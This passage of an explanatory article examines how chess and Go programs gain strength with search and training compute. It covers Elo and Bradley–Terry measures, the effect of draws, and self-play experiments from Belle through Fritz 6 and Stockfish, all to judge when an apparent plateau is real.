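# Returns to Computing Power in Game-Playing AI as a Guide to Future Progress, and What Counts as Evidence of a Plateau

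## How game-playing programs use computing power

Programs that play chess, Go and other board games get stronger when they run on faster machines or have more time for each move. Researchers have plotted strength against computing power since the 1970s, and forecasters have used the curves to guess how later machines would perform in games, and sometimes how artificial intelligence as a whole would progress. Ken Thompson drew one of the early curves from experiments with Belle, a dedicated chess machine that he and Joe Condon designed and built at Bell Laboratories in 1977. In an interview for the Computer History Museum, *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005), he recalled that in the early 1980s every doubling of "horsepower" added about a hundred rating points. He also called the curve "asymptotic", meaning that it bent towards an upper limit, but his measurements came from the steep part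 and he could not tell where it "rolled over".

Thompson therefore believed that playing strength would level off, although he had not seen it happen. He had good reason, since no program can play better than perfectly and the curve must stop rising somewhere, but his data did not extend that far. A curve that has flattened can look much like one whose data have run out, and a forecaster who confuses the two will badly misjudge the next machine. Telling them apart, and deciding how far to trust an extrapolation in the meantime, depends largely on how the program uses its computing power.

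### Searching for a move

Compute is the amount of calculation a program performs, measured in arithmetic operations, positions examined or processor time. *Search compute* is used to choose a move during the game, and *training compute* is used to teach a neural network to play before any game starts. Belle had no neural network, so all the compute in Thompson's curve is search compute.

A program searches by generating every legal move from the current position, then every reply to each of those moves, and so on, which produces a tree of possible continuations. One move by one player is a *ply*, so a program that searches eight plies looks at four moves by each side. Each position it examines is a *node*. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10^47, so the program has to stop long before most lines reach the end of the game. It then scores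 the positions where it stopped with an *evaluation function*, a quick formula based on what is visible on the board, chiefly which side has more and better pieces. A rule called minimax passes these scores back up the tree. A position takes the highest score among its continuations when the program is to move, and the lowest when the opponent is to move, because a sensible opponent will pick that one.

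Another ply helps mostly because the evaluation function takes no account of what happens next. The builders of the chess machine Deep Thought, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, describe a program that searches exactly eight plies and finds a line in which it wins a knight for a pawn on the eighth. If the opponent can take the knight's worth back on the very next move, the program will steer for an advantage that does not exist. A ninth ply exposes the mistake. (Nearly all programs also follow captures beyond the nominal depth until the position is quiet, which removes the crudest errors of this sort.)

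Searching deeper takes much more computation, though. If every position has *w* moves, a search of *d* plies ends in *w*^*d* positions. Hsu and colleagues take about 38 moves as typical for chess, so a search of eight plies ends in about 4.3 trillion positions. *Alpha-beta pruning* gets the same answer with far less work, as a small tree like those Plaat uses can show. Suppose the program has two moves, A and B, and has already found that A leads to a score of 3 after the opponent's best reply. It turns to B, and the first reply it examines leads to a score of 2. It can skip all the other replies to B, because the opponent can already hold B to 2 or less, which is worse than A.

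How much work alpha-beta saves depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. If the best move comes first at every node, the number of end positions falls to roughly the square root of *w*^*d*, so the same effort searches about twice as deep. The worst order saves nothing. According to Plaat, strong programs come close to the best case, because the first move they try is the best one at more than nine nodes in ten. Hsu and colleagues report that each extra ply multiplies the work by about six with alpha-beta, which agrees with the square root of 38, a little over 6. At that rate, eight plies come to about 1.7 million positions. Deep Thought, at 750,000 positions a second, would search them in a little over two seconds, compared with 67 days for the full tree.

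This approach works much less well for Go. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, give roughly 180 moves for a typical Go position, so even with ideal pruning, each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to search by about 13. They review *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method from 2006 that grows its tree one node at a time instead of searching every line to a fixed depth. The method repeats four steps. The program first moves down the existing tree, choosing a move at each node, and then adds a new node at the bottom. From there it plays random moves until the game ends. Finally, it uses the result to update the average at every node on the path.

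The cleverness is in how the program chooses on the way down. At each node it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + C × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average result of that move so far (0 for a loss, 1 for a win), n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position, and C is a constant, with √2 as the usual first guess. Say the position has had 100 visits. A move with an average of 0.55 after 60 tries gets 0.55 + 0.39 = 0.94. A move with a worse average, 0.45, but only 10 tries gets 0.45 + 0.96 = 1.41, and the program looks at that one next. As tries accumulate the second term shrinks and the average decides. The tree ends up deep along the promising lines and shallow elsewhere.

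With more compute, this method can run more repetitions, which makes its averages more reliable. The program can stop whenever its time is up and play the move that has done best. Świechowski and colleagues credit the method with raising Go programs from 14 kyu, an average amateur level, to 5 dan, an advanced amateur level. In chess it did poorly at first, and programs that used it in its traditional form remained much weaker than those built on alpha-beta search.

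### Training a network

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that replaced the hand-written evaluation function of earlier programs with a neural network trained entirely on games the program played against itself. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a number *v* that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Its parameters start out random, so the program's play is nearly random at first.

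Training then goes round a loop. To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 simulations. It plays no random games to the finish. Instead the network's move probabilities steer the search towards plausible moves, and its estimate *v* scores the position at the end of each simulation. The search visits some moves more often than others, and the visit counts, turned into proportions, make a new set of move probabilities. The program draws its move from these, does the same for the other side, and carries on until the game ends with a result *z* of −1, 0 or +1. Next comes the learning. The program adjusts the network's parameters to reduce

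(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

in which the first term penalises wrong estimates of the result, and the second penalises a gap between the network's move probabilities *p* and the search's proportions π. The last term only keeps the parameters θ from growing large. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The training loop improves the network because the network plays better with search than alone, as Jones (2021) explains in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. The network therefore always has a somewhat stronger player to imitate, and each improvement in the network makes that player stronger again. In nine hours of chess training, AlphaZero played 44 million games and its network was adjusted 700,000 times, each time on a batch of 4,096 positions. About 5,000 of Google's specialised chips used search to generate the games, while 64 chips of a newer generation adjusted the network,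 so by chip count most of the training compute went to search.

A trained program still searches during play, so its strength depends on the computing power used both in training and in play. Silver and colleagues plotted strength against the number of training steps, with thinking time fixed at one second a move, and separately against thinking time once training was finished. One curve can flatten while the other rises, so a claim that "returns to compute" have levelled off means little unless it specifies which kind of compute. Jones found in the board game Hex that the two kinds are partly interchangeable.

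AlphaZero also shows why node counts are hard to compare between programs. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program of the time, and it did not lose a game in a match of 100. AlphaZero did far more calculation on each node and gained far more from it. The number of nodes is a fair stand-in for compute within one program, but it can mislead by a factor of nearly a thousand when used to compare different programs.

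### Rating points and the logarithmic axis

Strength usually goes on the vertical axis as an *Elo rating*, a number that has meaning only by comparison with other players' numbers. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, the formula for the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win counting 1 and a draw one half. A lead of 100 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 0.64. A lead of 200 gives 0.76. A lead of 400 gives 1 / 1.1, or 0.91, which is odds of ten to one, and Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* introduces the scale in just that way. The 400 is a matter of convenience. As the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) explains, the US Chess Federation already called 200 points the width of a class of players, and putting twice that number in the formula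 makes one class worth a score of about 75 percent.

Compute goes on the horizontal axis, nearly always on a logarithmic scale, where each step to the right multiplies compute by a fixed factor. One reason is that compute varies so widely. The limits in Jones's Hex runs ranged from 10^12 operations on the smallest board to 10^17 on the largest, and an ordinary axis would crowd all but the largest values against the left edge. The better reason is that a logarithmic scale can make the plot of rating against compute a straight line. If each ply needs six times as much compute as the last, compute grows as 6^*p* for a search of *p* plies, so depth grows as the logarithm of compute. If each ply also adds the same number of rating points, rating rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

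Hsu and colleagues report that programmers in the 1970s found that each extra ply added about 200 points. If each extra ply takes six times as much compute, that is about 77 points per doubling of compute, roughly similar to the 100 that Thompson remembered. This *gain per doubling*, the points added when compute doubles and nothing else changes, is the slope of the line.

On an ordinary axis, the same numbers produce a curve that appears to level off, even though each ply still adds 200 points. Suppose the first search uses 1 unit of computing power. Searching one ply deeper takes 6 units in total, the next ply 36, and the next 216. The first 200 points therefore take up 5 units of the axis, the second 200 take up 30, and the third 180. Anyone who sees a plateau in such a plot should redraw it on a logarithmic axis before drawing conclusions. A logarithmic axis can mislead too, because the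 line on it is straight even though every further 200 points takes six times as much computing power as the 200 before.

### Kinds of flattening

For these curves, it is more useful to reserve the term *diminishing returns* for gains per doubling of computing power that shrink but stay above zero, such as 100 points, then 70, then 49. An economist might also apply the term to constant gains, since each one takes twice as much computing power as the last. Shrinking gains do not by themselves imply that a limit is close. If each gain is 70 percent of the last, the total approaches a limit of about 333 points. If each gain is instead 100 points divided by the number of doublings so far (100, 50, 33, 25 and so on), the total can in theory grow without limit. A handful of noisy measurements will often fit either pattern.

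A *demonstrated plateau* is a levelling-off that somebody has measured beyond the point where the curve flattens, precisely enough to rule out further gains above a stated size. In Jones's Hex experiments, individual networks improved and then stayed level as training continued, and the 1,024 games he played between each pair of saved versions are enough to measure the difference between two equally strong versions to within about 20 Elo points. An *untested plateau* is one that somebody infers at or beyond the end of the measured range, or from data too noisy to show it. It may be real, but nobody has checked yet. In *Elo Increase per Doubling*, a thread on a chess-programming forum, JuLieN quotes a fitted curve with an asymptote at 4209.7 points, along with the remark that the exercise is "just for fun". That plateau is untested because an asymptote always lies beyond the last data point.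 The point where Thompson's curve "rolled over" is also an untested plateau.

Even a well-measured plateau may be a *method limit*, which applies to one program or algorithm and which a different one can pass. According to Plaat, Go programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years. Then, in March 2016, AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1. AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search. Experts had expected play at that level to be at least ten years away.

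A *game ceiling* is the limit on playing strength set by perfect play, meaning play that never turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 legal positions, so a program can search every line to the end, and once it does, a faster computer would not improve its play. Chess must have a ceiling too, and most experts believe that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. The Elo rating of that ceiling is much less certain. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, estimates it at around 4000, arguing that a program of that strength could get at least a draw in any game. That is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but it does not show that the ceiling is near 4000, and nobody has measured it.

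## How the measure of strength shapes the curve

The same game results can produce a steep curve or a flat one, depending on the measure of strength. The usual measure is the Elo rating. An Elo curve can flatten while the program is still improving, so identifying a plateau requires knowing how the rating is calculated and what else can bend the curve.

### The strength behind the rating

An Elo rating is the logarithm of another quantity, *Bradley–Terry strength*, which takes its name from a statistical model of 1952. Each player has a strength γ, a positive number, and player *i*'s expected score against player *j* is

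γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a game to a lottery in which each player holds some number of tickets, γ. A player with 30 tickets beats a player with 10 in three games out of four.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, give the conversion as

rating = 400 × log₁₀ γ

so every 400 rating points stand for ten times the strength. They also spell out what this means for a rating that rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If the rating is *c* × log₁₀ *C*, where *C* is compute, then strength grows as *C*^α with α = *c*/400. A straight line in Elo is therefore a power law in strength. Doubling compute multiplies strength by 2^α and adds about 120 × α rating points. The 100 points per doubling that Thompson remembered correspond to an α of about 0.83. For training compute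 in two smaller games, Connect Four and Pentago, Neumann and Gros measured 0.55, or about 66 points per doubling.

The case of α = 1 is the easiest to follow. Each doubling of compute then doubles the odds against a fixed opponent. A program that starts level with its opponent would progress like this:

| Doublings of compute | Odds of winning | Win rate | Rise in win rate | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
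| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | | 0 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 17 | 120 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 13 | 241 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 9 | 361 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 5 | 482 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 3 | 602 |

When plotted against the number of doublings, the win rate seems to stall, the Elo lead rises in a straight line, and the odds rise more and more steeply. The fifth doubling adds little to the win rate only because the opponent was already losing almost every game. Against an opponent as strong as the program was after four doublings, the same fifth doubling would raise the win rate from 50 to 67 percent.

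### Bounded and unbounded measures

A win rate cannot exceed 100 percent, but the Elo formula sets no upper limit on a rating. Fogelson and colleagues examined how this difference affects whether the performance gap between two AI developers persists or closes when one developer's compute keeps growing faster than the other's. They consider any smooth measure P(*C*) that never falls as compute *C* increases. Both developers start with compute *C*₀, and after *t* years one has *a*^*t* × *C*₀ and the other has *b*^*t* × *C*₀, where *b* > *a* > 1. Fogelson and colleagues call the measure "meek" if the gap between the developers' scores shrinks to zero as the years pass, and "mighty" otherwise.

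Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both scores climb towards the same limit and eventually there is no room left between them. A measure without a limit can be meek too, but only if it grows extremely slowly. The boundary is log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. An unbounded measure is meek exactly when P(*C*) / log log *C* falls to zero as compute grows. (The theorem has a technical condition, which excludes curves whose slope against log log *C* never settles into a steady rise or fall.)

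Suppose both developers start with one unit of compute, and the follower multiplies it by 10 every year while the leader multiplies it by 100. At 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase, as in the table above, the leader is 400 points ahead after one year and 4,000 ahead after ten. If performance grew only as log log *C*, the lead would stay constant, because the leader has always had twice as many tenfold increases as the follower. Both would soon win close to 100 percent of games against a fixed opponent.

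In one of the simplest patterns of diminishing returns, which lies exactly on this boundary, each gain is 100 points divided by the number of doublings so far. The total then grows roughly as 100 times the natural logarithm of the number of doublings, which is itself a logarithm of compute. A program with twice as many doublings as its rival would stay about 69 points ahead, however many doublings both had. If each gain were instead 70 percent of the last, the lead would shrink toward zero as both programs advanced. Noisy measurements that fit both patterns therefore cannot show whether a lead in compute will keep giving an advantage in strength.

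A program's win rate against a fixed opponent levels off as it approaches 100%, even if the program keeps improving at the same rate, so the levelling off is not evidence that progress has stopped. When a program stops improving, its win rate, Elo rating and Bradley–Terry strength all level off. Anyone who reports a plateau should therefore first check whether it remains after converting the same results to Elo. If it disappears, it came from the percentage scale.

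The theorem describes what happens as compute grows without end, but not how soon it happens. Fogelson and colleagues note that under a meek measure the gap first widens and only later closes, which may take a long time. They treat Bradley–Terry strength as mighty, but allow that this depends on the game and on whether draws are possible. Although the Elo formula has no upper limit, chess has a game ceiling, so its Elo ratings probably have a limit too in the very long run. A straight line in Elo therefore describes only the range that has been measured.

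An unbounded measure isn't always the right one either. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any cheap smartphone can now beat a world chess champion. Further Elo points are useless to somebody who only wants to do that, but they are what somebody entering a computer championship needs. The choice between bounded and unbounded measures also comes up outside games. A test score stops at 100 percent, but there is no upper limit on the number of nines in a system's reliability (99 percent, 99.9 percent and so on) or on the length of task that an AI system can complete.

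### How draws compress ratings

Elo has a weakness of its own in games like chess, where strong players often draw. A draw counts as half a point, so each one pulls the stronger player's score towards 50 percent and the rating gap towards zero. Suppose the stronger of two programs always wins four games for every one it loses. With no draws, it scores 80 percent and leads by 241 points. If half the games are draws, it scores 65 percent and leads by 108, and if nine in ten are draws, it scores 53 percent and leads by 21.

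This can make the gain per doubling shrink even if the program's advantage in decisive games hardly changes. Adam Hair, in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a thread on a chess-programming forum, reports matches between two copies of the program Gaviota, one of which examined twice as many nodes per move as the other. With draws counted, the doubling from 2,000 nodes was worth 194 points and the doubling from 128,000 nodes only 124, a fall of 36 percent. When Hair left the draws out, the gain went from 265 to 245, a fall of 8 percent. Most of the apparent diminishing returns in this experiment came from draws. (Draws also became more common with depth in matches between copies of an older program, Fritz 6.)

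However, leaving out draws can hide how close programs are to the game's ceiling. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, two programs will draw more often as they approach perfection, so the rising draw rate partly reflects that ceiling. A program that wins four games, loses one and draws 9,995 has a 4-to-1 ratio of wins to losses but almost no points left to gain. Elo describes the points correctly but is a poor guide to whether the program is still finding better moves.

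Forum members have tried to estimate when doubling a chess program's thinking time would stop making it stronger. In *Doubling of time control* (2016), one of them fitted a curve to the gains of the program Komodo in matches against itself. Another participant, Kai Laskos, put the end point at a rating of 3700 to 3800 on CCRL, a rating list for chess programs, where every game would be a draw and another doubling would add nothing. This plateau is untested, and Laskos called a related estimate a guess.

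Draws also stop rating gaps from adding up. In *Add normalized game pair Elo to stats* (2024), a discussion opened by the Stockfish developer vondele, the participant Naphthalin gives an example from the top level. Program A may beat B by 20 rating points and B may beat C by 20, yet A may beat C by 60 or more. Adding up many small steps can therefore produce a lower curve than direct matches between distant versions.

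### Correcting for draws

The simplest remedy is to start games from positions that already favour one side, which produces far fewer draws. A collection of starting positions is called an *opening book*. Moving first also gives White an advantage. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) reports that the chess grandmaster Jonathan Rowson put White's usual score at 56 percent, which amounts to about 42 Elo points. To offset these advantages, testers play each opening twice with the colours reversed, and call the two games a *game pair*.

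A book of unbalanced openings causes a different distortion, as Naphthalin explains. From a lopsided position, the stronger program typically wins with the favoured side and draws with the other, scoring 1.5 points out of 2. That is 75 percent, or a lead of 191 Elo points, and a larger lead is hard to reach. If A scores 70 percent against B, and B scores 70 percent against C, A may score only 74 percent against C. The rating gaps from A to B and from B to C then add up to more than the gap measured directly between A and C, whereas with balanced openings they add up to less.

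*Normalized Elo* corrects for draws in another way. It is proportional to

(s − ½) / σ

where *s* is the average score per game and σ is the standard deviation of a single result, which measures how widely results scatter. The Stockfish project gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which it considers a convincing victory. The score is 58.5 percent, or only 60 Elo points. With so many draws, σ is about 0.21 and the ratio is 0.40. If a program reached the same 58.5 percent without any draws, σ would be 0.49 and the ratio 0.17.

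Multiplying the ratio by the square root of the number of games shows how easily luck could explain the result. In the thread *Ways to avoid "Draw Death" in Computer Chess*, a participant applies this test to three matches with a threshold of 1.96, and treats a value of 1.01 as undecided. Over 100 games, the match with 79 draws reaches 4.0, well above the threshold, while the match without draws reaches only 1.7 and remains undecided, even though standard Elo gives both winners the same 60 points.

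Stockfish's developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, with test thresholds stated in normalized Elo. According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, this keeps the expected length of a test from depending on the draw rate or the opening book. In the 2024 discussion, Michel Van den Bergh explained that normalized Elo is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of games needed to prove one program stronger, so doubling it cuts the games needed to a quarter. Normalized Elo measures how easily a tester can detect a difference, which is not quite the same as its size.

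Diminishing returns remain after the correction. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of the project's test results, includes matches between copies of the program that differ by one ply of search depth. The ninth ply added 186 Elo points and the eighteenth added 52, a fall of 72 percent. In normalized Elo, the gain fell 64 percent, from 289 to 105. Draws account for some of this flattening, but a much smaller share than in Hair's experiment.

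A newer proposal, *normalized game pair Elo*, works from pairs of games:

100 × log₁₀ [(2 × WW + WD) / (2 × LL + LD)]

WW is the number of pairs in which the program won both games, and WD the number in which it won one and drew the other. LL and LD are the same for losses. Pairs that finish level drop out. Stockfish's developers tried the formula on matches between Stockfish 17 and the older Stockfish 14, in games of 10 and of 60 seconds per side (plus a small increment for each move). They used a book of ordinary three-move openings and another of lopsided ones. They also ran matches in which Stockfish 14 had four times as long to think. That is two doublings, so half the drop in Stockfish 17's lead gives a rough gain per doubling for Stockfish 14:

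| Measure and opening book | Lead, 10 s | Lead, 60 s | Gain per doubling, 10 s | Gain per doubling, 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, ordinary openings | 108 | 72 | 49 | 26 |
| Elo, lopsided openings | 165 | 164 | 62 | 38 |
| Game pair Elo, ordinary openings | 155 | 205 | 66 | 52 |
| Game pair Elo, lopsided openings | 185 | 221 | 72 | 61 |

The newer program's lead shrinks, holds steady or grows as the games get longer, depending on the row. The gain per doubling falls in every row, by nearly half in the first and by about 15 percent in the last. Stockfish 14 therefore does have diminishing returns to thinking time, but how severe they look depends heavily on the measure.

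Another way around the problem is to measure strength directly in compute, as the number of times more thinking time the weaker program needs to draw level. Stockfish's developers call this the *equivalent time odds*, and it does not depend on any definition of Elo. They put it at about 6 in the short games and 16 in the longer ones. The second figure is outside the range of the matches they list, which give the weaker program at most eight times as much time. At that limit, Stockfish 17 was still ahead by 46 Elo points on the lopsided book and by 7 on the ordinary one.

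Van den Bergh asked whether anyone could prove, for some reasonable model, that game pair Elo does not depend on the opening book, and whether a write-up existed. The discussion ended without one. Naphthalin designed the measure for very strong programs. Among players rated around 2000, a gap of 100 ordinary Elo points is only about 50 on the new scale, so on a curve that runs from weak programs to strong ones, a point of game pair Elo would not equal the same amount of ordinary Elo throughout.

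### Who plays whom

Many compute curves come from self-play matches, in which two copies of one program differ only in compute. There is good reason to suspect that these matches exaggerate the benefit of extra compute. The copies share an evaluation function, so they misjudge the same positions, and the copy that searches deeper is well placed to exploit whatever the other overlooks. Against a different program, some games are decided by weaknesses that extra search does not fix.

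The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. Successive versions of Stockfish allow a rough check, although they differ in code as well as compute. The project announced gains over version 17 of up to 20 points for Stockfish 17.1 and up to 46 for Stockfish 18, which implies a gain of about 26 points from 17.1 to 18. Ed Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports 27,000 games played by version 18 against a field made up mostly of other programs, and rates it 28 points above 17.1. The two figures are close, so matches between Stockfish versions did not overstate the gain in this case.

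Another difficulty is that no list of ratings can describe a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that the ratings then depend on who plays whom. Suppose each player wins two-thirds of its games against the player it usually beats, which corresponds to a rating gap of 120 points. If the only games are A against B and B against C, A ends up 240 points above C. If the only games are B against C and C against A, B ends up 240 points above A. If all three play each other equally often, their ratings are equal.

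The theorem of Hamilton and colleagues applies whenever rating gaps fail to add up, which can happen because of draws at the top level of chess as well as because of cycles. If a curve is measured by having each version play only the version with half its compute, a different schedule of matches could change the curve's shape.

Elo can put players in the wrong order even without cycles. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a case in which player A narrowly beats players B and C, while B beats C easily. If A wins 51 percent of its games against each opponent and B wins 99 percent of its games against C, B gets the highest rating despite losing to A, because its results against C raise its rating more than its narrow losses to A lower it.

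Cycles are probably a minor problem for the strongest chess and Go programs. Bertrand and colleagues describe both games as mostly free of them, unlike the video game StarCraft II. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) cites earlier work that found, across a wide range of games, many cycles among players of medium skill and very few among the best. A curve that starts with weak programs passes through medium skill levels, where ratings are less trustworthy.

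Changing the pool of opponents causes more trouble in practice. Because ratings are relative, every rating list must anchor its scale to some player, and ratings from lists with different anchors are not comparable. The Stockfish project warns that a list's mix of opponents strongly affects the result, especially if it includes weaker programs, and that an accurate measurement at Stockfish's level typically takes tens of thousands of games. It considers a rating on the human scale almost impossible, because a human would have to play Stockfish until they had at least a few wins and draws.

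Stockfish 15.1 had a rating above 4000 on some lists, higher than Friedel's estimate for perfect play. The later and stronger Stockfish 18 has a rating of 3804 on Schröder's list. A graph combining the two ratings would show a decline of about 200 points, even though the program had kept improving.

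## Returns to deeper search in chess

The earliest curves of chess strength against computing power compared different programs. In 1978 the computer scientist Monty Newborn counted how many nodes various programs searched in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move, and compared the counts with the programs' tournament results. He suggested that doubling a program's speed adds about 100 rating points. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) credits James Gillogly with independently drawing a similar "technology curve" in the same year.

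A program that searches more nodes than its rivals may also evaluate positions better, so Newborn's comparison could not show how much of the difference in playing strength came from speed. Self-play matches can isolate that effect because they use two copies of the same program that differ only in compute. Most of the evidence on search in chess comes from these matches, though they may exaggerate the gains because both copies have the same weaknesses.

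### The first self-play matches

Ken Thompson published the first self-play results in 1982. A version of Belle that searched four plies played 20 games against one that searched three, the five-ply version played the four-ply version, and so on up to eight plies against seven. Each extra ply added 246 points on average. If a ply multiplies the work by 5.5, as Thompson and Joe Condon assumed, it requires about 2.46 doublings of computing power, which also comes to 246 points at Newborn's 100 points per doubling. The exact agreement is luck, because 20 games are too few to measure the gain from a ply precisely. For example, the five-ply version beat the four-ply version by 14½ to 5½, which corresponds to 168 points, but that score is compatible with a true gain of anywhere from about 20 to about 425 points.

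In a second experiment, which Condon and Thompson published in 1983, six versions of Belle searching four to nine plies all played each other. Each extra ply added an average of 217 rating points. Ratings followed Newborn's rule from four plies to six and then rose more slowly than it predicts. Condon and Thompson left any major conclusions to the reader, but Thompson probably had this slowdown in mind when he later called the curve asymptotic.

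Other programmers repeated the experiment with their own programs over the next 14 years:

| Year | Program | What the experimenters varied | Games per match | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | depth, 3 to 8 plies | 20 | 246 per ply |
| 1983 | Belle | depth, 4 to 9 plies | 20 | 217 per ply |
| 1988 | TechMate | thinking time | 32 to 1,367 | 156 per doubling |
| 1990 | Hitech | depth, 4 to 9 plies | 16 | 195 per ply |
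| 1990 | Lotech | depth, 4 to 9 plies | 16 | 232 per ply |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | number of processors | 50 | 109 per doubling |
| 1996 | Phoenix | depth, 3 to 9 plies | 20 | 228 per ply |
| 1997 | The Turk | depth, 3 to 9 plies | 80 | about 200 per ply |

The averages agree fairly well, but the shapes of the curves differ. Hitech's gains seemed to shrink a little from six plies on, as Belle's had. Phoenix fell short only in its last match, nine plies against eight. Zugzwang ran on a parallel computer, and its curve showed no sign of a bend over nine doublings of speed, to about 500 times the original. The Turk's deeper versions scored better and better from six plies on, which would mean increasing returns. TechMate showed slight diminishing returns at long thinking times, where it had also played the fewest games.

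Lotech, a version of Hitech with some of its chess knowledge removed, gained 37 more points per ply than the full program. That would make sense if search partly makes up for missing knowledge, but matches of 16 games are weak evidence for it.

Heinz reanalysed all these experiments and concluded that none of them measured the differences in strength with any confidence. He calculated that testing for diminishing returns takes at least 1,000 games per match. He also complained that "fixed depth" had two meanings. In theory, a nine-ply search follows every line for exactly nine plies, but in practice a chess program limited to nine plies follows some lines further and abandons others early, so a ply in one program may be quite different from a ply in another. Outsiders also could not check the results, because the programs were private and several ran on special hardware.

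### Can mistakes hide diminishing returns?

In Othello and checkers, each further ply of search had brought less benefit than the last, but by 1997 chess still looked like an exception. A chess program scored roughly 80 percent against a copy that searched one ply less. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, argued that chess has diminishing returns too, but that the effect is hidden because programs searching up to nine plies make so many errors and because self-play games are unusually long.

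A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a game lasts 60 moves and the first serious mistake loses it. The shallower program makes such a mistake on 8 percent of its moves and the deeper one on 4 percent. Nearly every game then has a winner, and the deeper program wins about two in three. If both programs search one ply deeper, their error rates fall to 4 and 2 percent. Returns have diminished, since the deeper program's one-ply advantage now prevents half as many mistakes as before, but that program still wins about two games in three because the score depends on the ratio of the two error rates.

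The deeper program's score drops only once mistakes are so rare that many games finish without one. At error rates of 0.4 and 0.2 percent, about 70 percent of games end in a draw and the deeper program scores 55 percent. In longer games, mistakes must be even rarer before the score drops, because there are more chances to make one.

Junghanns and colleagues therefore looked for evidence outside match results. They had Phoenix and The Turk search about 1,000 positions from self-play games to nine plies and recorded, among other things, each new best move the programs found. In *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (1997), Junghanns and Schaeffer applied a new measure, the "noisy oracle", to chess, Othello and checkers. They called the published straight lines for chess "misleading" and attributed them to properties of chess and of chess programs.

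Heinz was not convinced that these claims would survive rigorous statistical testing. The match results of The Turk, a program Junghanns had helped to write, if anything suggested the opposite. The argument is also hard to refute with data from shallow searches, because it already accounts for their showing a constant gain per ply. But it does imply that in deeper searches, as programs make fewer mistakes, draws should become more common and the gain per ply should fall.

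### The Fritz 6 experiment

Heinz's own experiment was the first to go beyond nine plies and the first with thousands of games in a match. He used Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time, so that anybody could buy a copy and repeat the work. He switched off its learning and its endgame databases, gave both copies the same amount of memory, and had them play each opening twice with colours reversed. To check the openings, he first ran 2,500 games between identical copies searching eight plies. White scored 51.4 percent, which he considered fair enough. The seven matches that followed took 14,650 games, for a total of 17,150:

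| Plies | Games | Deeper copy won | Drawn | Deeper copy lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
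| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The gain per ply halves between the second match and the last. The fall is too large to be chance, since Heinz's 95 percent ranges for the two shallowest matches do not overlap those for the four deepest. He could not establish the exact shape of the decline. The results are still consistent with one constant gain up to eight plies and a smaller constant gain after that, though he thought this highly unlikely because the scores fell so steadily.

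Draws rose from 30 to 52 percent, much as one would expect from the argument about hidden errors. But in the simplified example above, draws replace both wins and losses, and the ratio between them stays the same. In Heinz's matches, the deeper copy kept losing about 11 percent of its games while winning fewer, so its ratio of wins to losses fell from 5.6 in the second match to 3.0 in the last. If draws are left out, the gain falls by 37 percent from its peak instead of 50. Draws therefore account for part of the flattening, but the deeper copy's advantage in decisive games also shrank.

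Fritz 6 was only one program, and Heinz himself wanted tests of others, to rule out "weird artifacts". Stockfish now provides a much longer series. In the matches between copies that differ by one ply, Stockfish lists results for every depth from 2 to 18. The gains from the early plies zigzag without falling: 170 points for the second ply, then 92, 146, 109, 153, 131, 191 and 186. The steady decline starts only at the tenth ply. Somebody who had stopped at nine plies, as every experimenter before Heinz did, would have found no diminishing returns here either. (The plies are not equivalent, because Stockfish skips far more of the tree than Belle did.)

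### How often deeper search changes the move

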